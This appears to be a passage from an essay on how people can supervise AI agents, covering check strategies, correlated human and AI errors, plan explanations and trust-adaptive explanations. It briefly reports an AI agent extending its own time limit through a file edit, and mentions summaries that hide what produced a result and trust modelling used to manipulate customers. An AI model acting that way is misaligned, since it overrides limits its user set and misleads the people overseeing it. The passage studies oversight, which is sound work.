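Random checks are good at finding errors that recur. If an agent has misaligned two columns of data, the fault may affect many later actions, and she needs to find only one of them. Random checks will usually miss a single bad payment. They may also take longer than the 30 seconds assumed in the table, because someone who has not been following the work has to reconstruct what led to each action. If each check takes 90 seconds, she can check only ten actions in her 15 minutes. Her chance of finding a single error falls to 4%, and her chance of finding the repeated one falls to 59%.

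Checking decision points lets the user spend her time where a mistake would do most harm, and she can check before the agent acts. Having something to decide may also keep her more engaged than watching would. How well this works depends on who chooses the points. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, according to which the system asks permission before "actions of consequence". A rule that covered payments and deletions would not have caught the AI Scientist extending its own time limit, because that was an ordinary file edit. A better rule would also stop the agent before it changed any limit the user had set or handed work to another agent.

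She could also combine the two methods by spending a minute on each of the ten decision points and using the remaining five minutes to check ten routine actions at random, assuming each takes 30 seconds. She would have about a 60% chance of finding the repeated error, and she would still find the error in the decision if a minute was enough to recognise it. For work that takes hours, this seems a better use of 15 minutes than either method alone, though the best division depends on which errors the agent tends to make. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for these checks, because displayed reasoning can leave out what actually produced a result.

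With 20 fast agents, even this becomes impractical. The National Academies accept that when AI works very fast or handles too much information, nobody can expect a person to step in before an error occurs. The person may still be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves. Much of her influence then comes from what she sets up beforehand. If she gives the agents a copy of the data and no access to the original, she can miss most of their actions and still recover the data when she finds a mistake.

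## How much of the two models should match

A supervisor can catch an agent's mistake only if she does not make the same one herself. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* (Holder, Huang and colleagues) argues that people and AI systems work better together the better they understand one another's capabilities, limits, inputs, outputs and contexts. That is plausible for coordination, but a user who comes to see every case as the AI sees it will also accept its errors.

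### When both make the same mistake

Suppose a user and an AI answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions separately. The user is wrong on 20% of them and the AI on 10%. How many of the AI's 100 errors she could catch depends on how often the two are wrong together. If p and q are their error rates and r is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

This follows from the definition of correlation. If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0, the covariance of the two scores is P(both wrong) − pq, which is zero when the errors are independent. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)), gives r, and rearranging gives the formula.

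Here pq is 0.02 and the square root is √(0.16 × 0.09) = 0.12. If the errors are independent, the user and the AI are both wrong on 2% of questions, so the user is right on 80% of the AI's errors. If the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong on 0.02 + 0.06 = 8% of questions, and the user is right on only 20% of the AI's errors.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
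| Both right | 720 | 780 |
| AI right, user wrong | 180 | 120 |
| AI wrong, user right | 80 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Questions on which they agree | 740 | 860 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 2.7% | 9.3% |

The user's accuracy is the same in both columns, and so is the AI's. They agree more often in the second, so a researcher who measured shared awareness by agreement, as in the Mars task, would prefer it. But agreement there is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, because an answer they both give is wrong 9.3% of the time, hardly better than the AI's 10% alone.

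Disagreement is also less useful when errors are correlated. With independent errors, the user and the AI disagree on 260 questions. The AI is right on 180 of them, so she should not simply insist on her own answer, but if she rechecks all 260 she will cover 80 of the AI's 100 errors. With a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on 140 questions, and rechecking those covers only 20 of the errors.

Adopting the AI's picture can move a user from the first column towards the second. Suppose a ship's officer keeps her own chart, which does not contain the misprints in the route system's chart. If she switches to the system's clearer display, she may make fewer mistakes, but she will share its misprints. Even if the switch halved her error rate to 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between her errors and the system's, she would be right in only 45% of the cases where the system was wrong, compared with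 80% before.

### How much people's errors overlap with an AI's

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the overlap on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and counted the most common answer among three people as a committee's answer. Committees working alone were right on 62.5% of questions, and Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, was right on 65.3%.

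The committees were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. If their errors had been independent of Sonnet's, they would have been right on 62.5%. The correlation between people's errors and the models' was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and those of Google's Gemini. Committees were therefore a weaker check on a model than their accuracy suggests, but their errors overlapped less with the model's than a second model's errors did.

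Help from a model removed much of this difference. In one design, Sonnet offered people up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. In another, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The committees' overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%. But their accuracy on questions the model had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini, while their accuracy on questions the model had got right rose enough to make up for it.

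From these figures, we calculate that the correlation between the committees' errors and Sonnet's rose from about 0.39 to 0.62 when the committees had Sonnet's help. Their errors then overlapped with Sonnet's about as much as Gemini's did.

Offering people alternatives did not protect them from Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying models, and 16% on one about values in conversation. Choosing at random would have been right more often. The list was in random order and Sonnet's confidence was hidden, so people were not just deferring to its top answer. They may have found the wrong answer convincing for the same reasons that led Sonnet to it, or the questions may mislead everyone.

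Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design these comparisons to identify the effect of assistance. They also scored people against answers the models gave separately to the same questions, which sometimes differed from the advice people saw. On two of the eight datasets, the separately tested models could search the web, but the assistants could not. The fall in useful corrections is large, but these differences may explain some of it.

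*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al.) found smaller gains from AI assistance on a task where the AI's errors were more closely correlated with people's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people's and language models' forecasting errors are positively correlated, and that prompting a model to reason differently from people did not reliably change this.

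Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose a limit on how much correlation a team can tolerate. Above this threshold, no method of combining two answers by confidence can beat the better partner. But their simple formula for the threshold is exact only when both partners do little better than chance. For the user and AI above, it gives 3.1, which is no help because a correlation can't exceed 1.

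### Counting the same evidence twice

A user should also infer little from the AI's agreement if they have both looked at the same facts. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a user who ignores this overlap and treats the AI's evidence as new.

Suppose a user weighs ten equally informative clues and is right 80% of the time. The AI uses only four of those clues and is right 70% of the time. Under Kong and colleagues' model, if she combines its verdict with her own as though the two were independent, she counts those four clues twice and her accuracy falls to about 79%. That loss is small, but the effect on her confidence may matter more, because she feels surer whenever the AI agrees, even though its verdict gives her no new information.

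If she gave the AI only about a quarter of that weight, nearly all of the loss would disappear. Distrust can therefore compensate for double-counting, and Kong and colleagues conclude that the most accurate user is not always the one who gives the AI the weight it deserves. Distrust is still not a good general policy. In their data on 643 people answering multiple-choice questions, AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would. Kong and colleagues estimate that better-calibrated trust would have added another 2.6 points for users of GPT-4o and almost nothing for users of a weaker model.

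What the AI shares also matters. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues (2026) in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's verdict. A user who interprets the evidence herself can reach a different conclusion from the model's. The evidence can also be wrong, so she can check the AI better if at least some of her evidence comes from another source.

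### Different pictures for different roles

Some human factors researchers argue that team members do not need the same picture of a situation. *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2006) treats awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. Each member holds the part that their role requires, and these parts must be compatible but need not be identical. Two people may understand the same radar screen differently because they use it for different purposes. The priority is getting information to whoever needs it at the right time.

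On a ship, a lookout might know about nearby fishing boats and an engineer about a failing pump, while the route system has data on the tides. The captain doesn't need to know all of this, but she needs to hear about the pump before she approves a route that depends on full speed. This arrangement also keeps the lookout somewhat independent of the route system, so he can contradict it based on what he sees through the window.

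Endsley replied to this and other criticisms in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015). Her account never required every member to know everything, since shared situation awareness covers only what the members' goals have in common. She also objects to attributing awareness to equipment, because only a person can be aware of the information a display holds.

In practice the two sides would often design similar displays, with different information for different roles. Endsley's objection matters more when something goes wrong. A warning on a screen that nobody has read is somewhere in the system, but it won't stop an officer from accepting a bad route. To explain overreliance, we need to know what the person who accepted the output knew at the time.

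Nancy Cooke and her colleagues moved further from shared knowledge in *Interactive Team Cognition* (2013), arguing that a team's cognition is something its members do together and that researchers should study it by observing their interaction. In much of their work, a pilot, a navigator and a photographer jointly controlled a simulated uninhabited aircraft. Researchers can test such a team by introducing a problem, such as a broken communication link, and recording who tells whom about it and whether the team finds a way round it.

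A similar test for the ship would cut off the route system's weather data and check whether the system reports the loss, whether the officer asks what it affects, and whether they settle on a safe route in time. She might do well without being able to describe the system's reasoning. But good coordination, like agreement, doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a team that communicates smoothly can still follow a bad route.

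Chiou and Lee make a related argument about trust in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. They think giving people information will not be enough for human-AI teams in the long run, and that designers should also consider "responsivity", the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. A responsive system would tell the user about a limitation when it becomes relevant instead of leaving it in the terms of use. Chiou and Lee have drafted five criteria for assessing responsivity but have not yet tested them with users.

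None of these positions implies that a user should know less about the AI. Knowledge of the AI's limits carries the least risk of shared error of anything the user and the AI might have in common. An officer who knows that the system fails in storms does not start judging storms the way the system does. Showing her the system's reasoning is riskier, particularly if she reads it before forming her own view. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (2025) treats mutual understanding and better joint performance as separate goals. This seems right, since a display can improve one while harming the other.

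### Do these concepts explain anything?

A more radical objection is that terms such as situation awareness are not good explanations at all. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel compare such terms to everyday psychological explanations, using complacency as their main example. They argue that these terms replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into measurable parts, that no observation could refute them, and that people apply them too widely.

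Suppose an investigator says that a ship ran aground because its officers lost situation awareness. If his only evidence is that they did not know where they were, he has redescribed the accident without explaining it. It is just as circular to infer that a user overtrusted an AI from the fact that she accepted its bad advice, and then give overtrust as the reason she accepted it.

In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied that a large body of experiments supports all three concepts, that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and that the concepts are distinct from performance. An operator can understand a situation and still choose badly, or misunderstand it and choose well by luck.

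The reply succeeds where researchers measure awareness separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In the convoy experiments, people with the best scores for perceiving their surroundings were not the least likely to accept wrong suggestions. That result contradicted a simple version of the theory, so the theory is falsifiable. But the same experiments counted wrong acceptances as complacency, a practice that Dekker and Hollnagel criticise. Their advice to break large concepts down is also sound. For example, it is more useful to ask whether a convoy operator knew that the hazard had cleared than whether she had good situation awareness.

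### Changing the user's model to fit the AI's plan

In computer science, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives a precise version of the idea that two models should match. A plan can be the best one under the AI's model but look foolish under the user's. The paper therefore defines an explanation as a set of changes to the user's model that makes the plan look better. A complete explanation makes it look like the best plan available.

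Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The AI's plan is cheapest in its own model but not in the user's. The AI searches for the smallest set of changes that turns the user's model into a new one, M′, in which

C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

Every change to the user's model must bring it closer to the AI's. The Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may fall over. Someone who doesn't know this will think the tucking is a waste of time. The smallest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. It leaves out that tucking also lowers the body, because the plan makes sense without that fact.

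The route system is a simpler case. Suppose it recommends the outer route, and its estimates differ from the officer's for all three routes.

| Route | Officer's estimate | AI's estimate | Officer's estimate after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strait | 4 hours | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| Canal | 7 hours | 8 hours | 7 hours |
| Outer route | 6 hours | 5 hours | 6 hours |

The officer would choose the strait. Telling her about the canal, the outer route, or both would not change her choice. Telling her that she would have to wait three hours for the tide in the strait is enough to make the outer route look best, so the smallest complete explanation corrects only one of her three beliefs.

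Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated planning problems. In one set, where the two models differed in ten ways, the smallest explanation contained only one or two changes. On one problem, the time needed to find the smallest explanation went from 18 seconds to almost two hours as the number of differences rose from three to ten.

Now suppose the AI's tide table is out of date and there is no wait, so the officer was right about the strait. The method still produces the same explanation. If she believes it, she replaces a true belief with a false one and takes a slower route. The two models now match on this point, which removes the disagreement that might have exposed the error. Similarly, if the AI's chart lacked a sandbank that the officer knew about, the method would produce a false explanation that there was no sandbank.

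The explanation is faithful because the tide table did determine the recommendation. Chakraborti and colleagues require explanations to agree with the AI's own model, and note that relaxing this requirement would let the AI deceive people. The requirement prevents the AI from lying, but its model can still be mistaken. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) states the underlying assumption that the AI's model represents the ground truth. The 2017 tests relied on the same assumption, since the researchers created each simulated user by deleting parts of the AI's model, so the user was wrong wherever the two differed.

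The method also needs to know what the user believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots that help people with disabilities, because these users would find it cumbersome to set out everything they think. There may also be several equally small explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users do not value them equally.

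People seem to find such explanations natural. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), participants in studies that displayed planning problems on maps understood the explanations and thought them necessary. To test for overreliance, researchers would have to include some plans based on false assumptions and see whether people still objected to them after reading the explanation.

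The search for differences could be useful even when the AI is wrong, if designers had the AI present what it found as a question. The system could ask the officer, "My tide table gives a three-hour wait in the strait. Does yours?" She could check in a minute, and whichever of them was wrong would correct their model. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the user to negotiate and update the AI's model instead of her own. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) describes a dialogue in which the AI proposes explanations and the user responds to each, but it assumes that both are truthful and communication is perfect.

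*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) lets the user take more of the initiative. She can add a constraint, such as going through the strait, and have the system replan. She would then see a seven-hour voyage that includes a three-hour wait, and know which figure to check. With either approach, a difference between the models gives the user a reason to look something up.

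### Adapting the AI to the user's trust

An AI could respond to how much the user trusts it instead of changing what she believes about the world. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested assistants that argued against their own advice when trust was high and for it when trust was low.

Their participants each worked through 30 problems. On every problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. The AI was simulated. In one version, it was right 71% of the time and its stated confidence was accurate. In another, which only members of the public used, it was right 64% of the time and its stated confidence was too high.

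The researchers counted only problems on which the participant had first disagreed with the AI. Without any intervention, doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they reported high trust, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

In the main experiments, each group had 30 members of the public or 20 doctors. When trust was above 8, one group saw a counter-explanation with one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. Another group saw an explanation in favour of the answer when trust was below 5. Other groups saw these on every problem or not at all.

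| | Counter-explanation when trust was high | Supporting explanation when trust was low |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect, compared with no explanation | Overreliance fell by 10–23% | Underreliance fell by 13–31% |
| Overreliance and underreliance added together | Fell by 19–36% | Fell by 9–38% |
| Accuracy of final answers | Rose by 8–20% | Rose by 10–19% |

The ranges cover the three combinations of task and AI, but only at moments when trust was high or low enough to trigger the explanation. The middle row is the most informative. When this total falls, the gap widens between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

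Showing counter-explanations on every problem helped less than showing them only when trust was high. With the overconfident AI, it made people with high trust do worse than showing none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine counter-explanations less closely when they always appear. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance on the science questions, so some of the benefit of counter-explanations may come from interrupting a quick decision.

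The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, in a test with 30 people per group. Overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. Across high-trust and low-trust moments, the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones rose from about 17 to 32 points.

The way the counter-explanations were produced may help to explain this. The model answered each question ten times, and the counter-explanation came from an attempt that had reached the other answer. If all ten attempts agreed, there was no counter-explanation to show. Counter-explanations were therefore more likely to appear when the model was unsure, so whether one appeared gave information about the answer.

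The evidence comes from small groups, and comparing moments of high trust is not quite fair, because the explanations people had already seen could affect who reached high trust later. High trust is also not always overtrust, and Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that a better rule would compare trust with the AI's reliability.

The assistants also had an unusual advantage because participants reported their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of right and wrong answers instead. Their best method's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with participants' ratings, and no method scored above 0.5 for detecting either high or low trust, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A method could score 0.5 if it missed half of the moments of high trust and half of its alarms were false.

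*Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) draws on research into grave decisions to argue that, in many contexts, an AI should gauge people's tendency to overtrust it and counteract that tendency where necessary. To do this, the AI would need a model of the user, whether or not the user had a good model of the AI.

A company could also use such a model to detect when customers were starting to doubt its product, and then give them supporting explanations to keep them paying. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using these methods to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the AI is modelling their trust.

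Even an honest system can recognise overtrust only if it has some estimate of its own reliability. The route system with the outdated tide table would assess an officer's complete trust in it as justified, so it would have no basis for warning her. She would need another tide table to discover the error.
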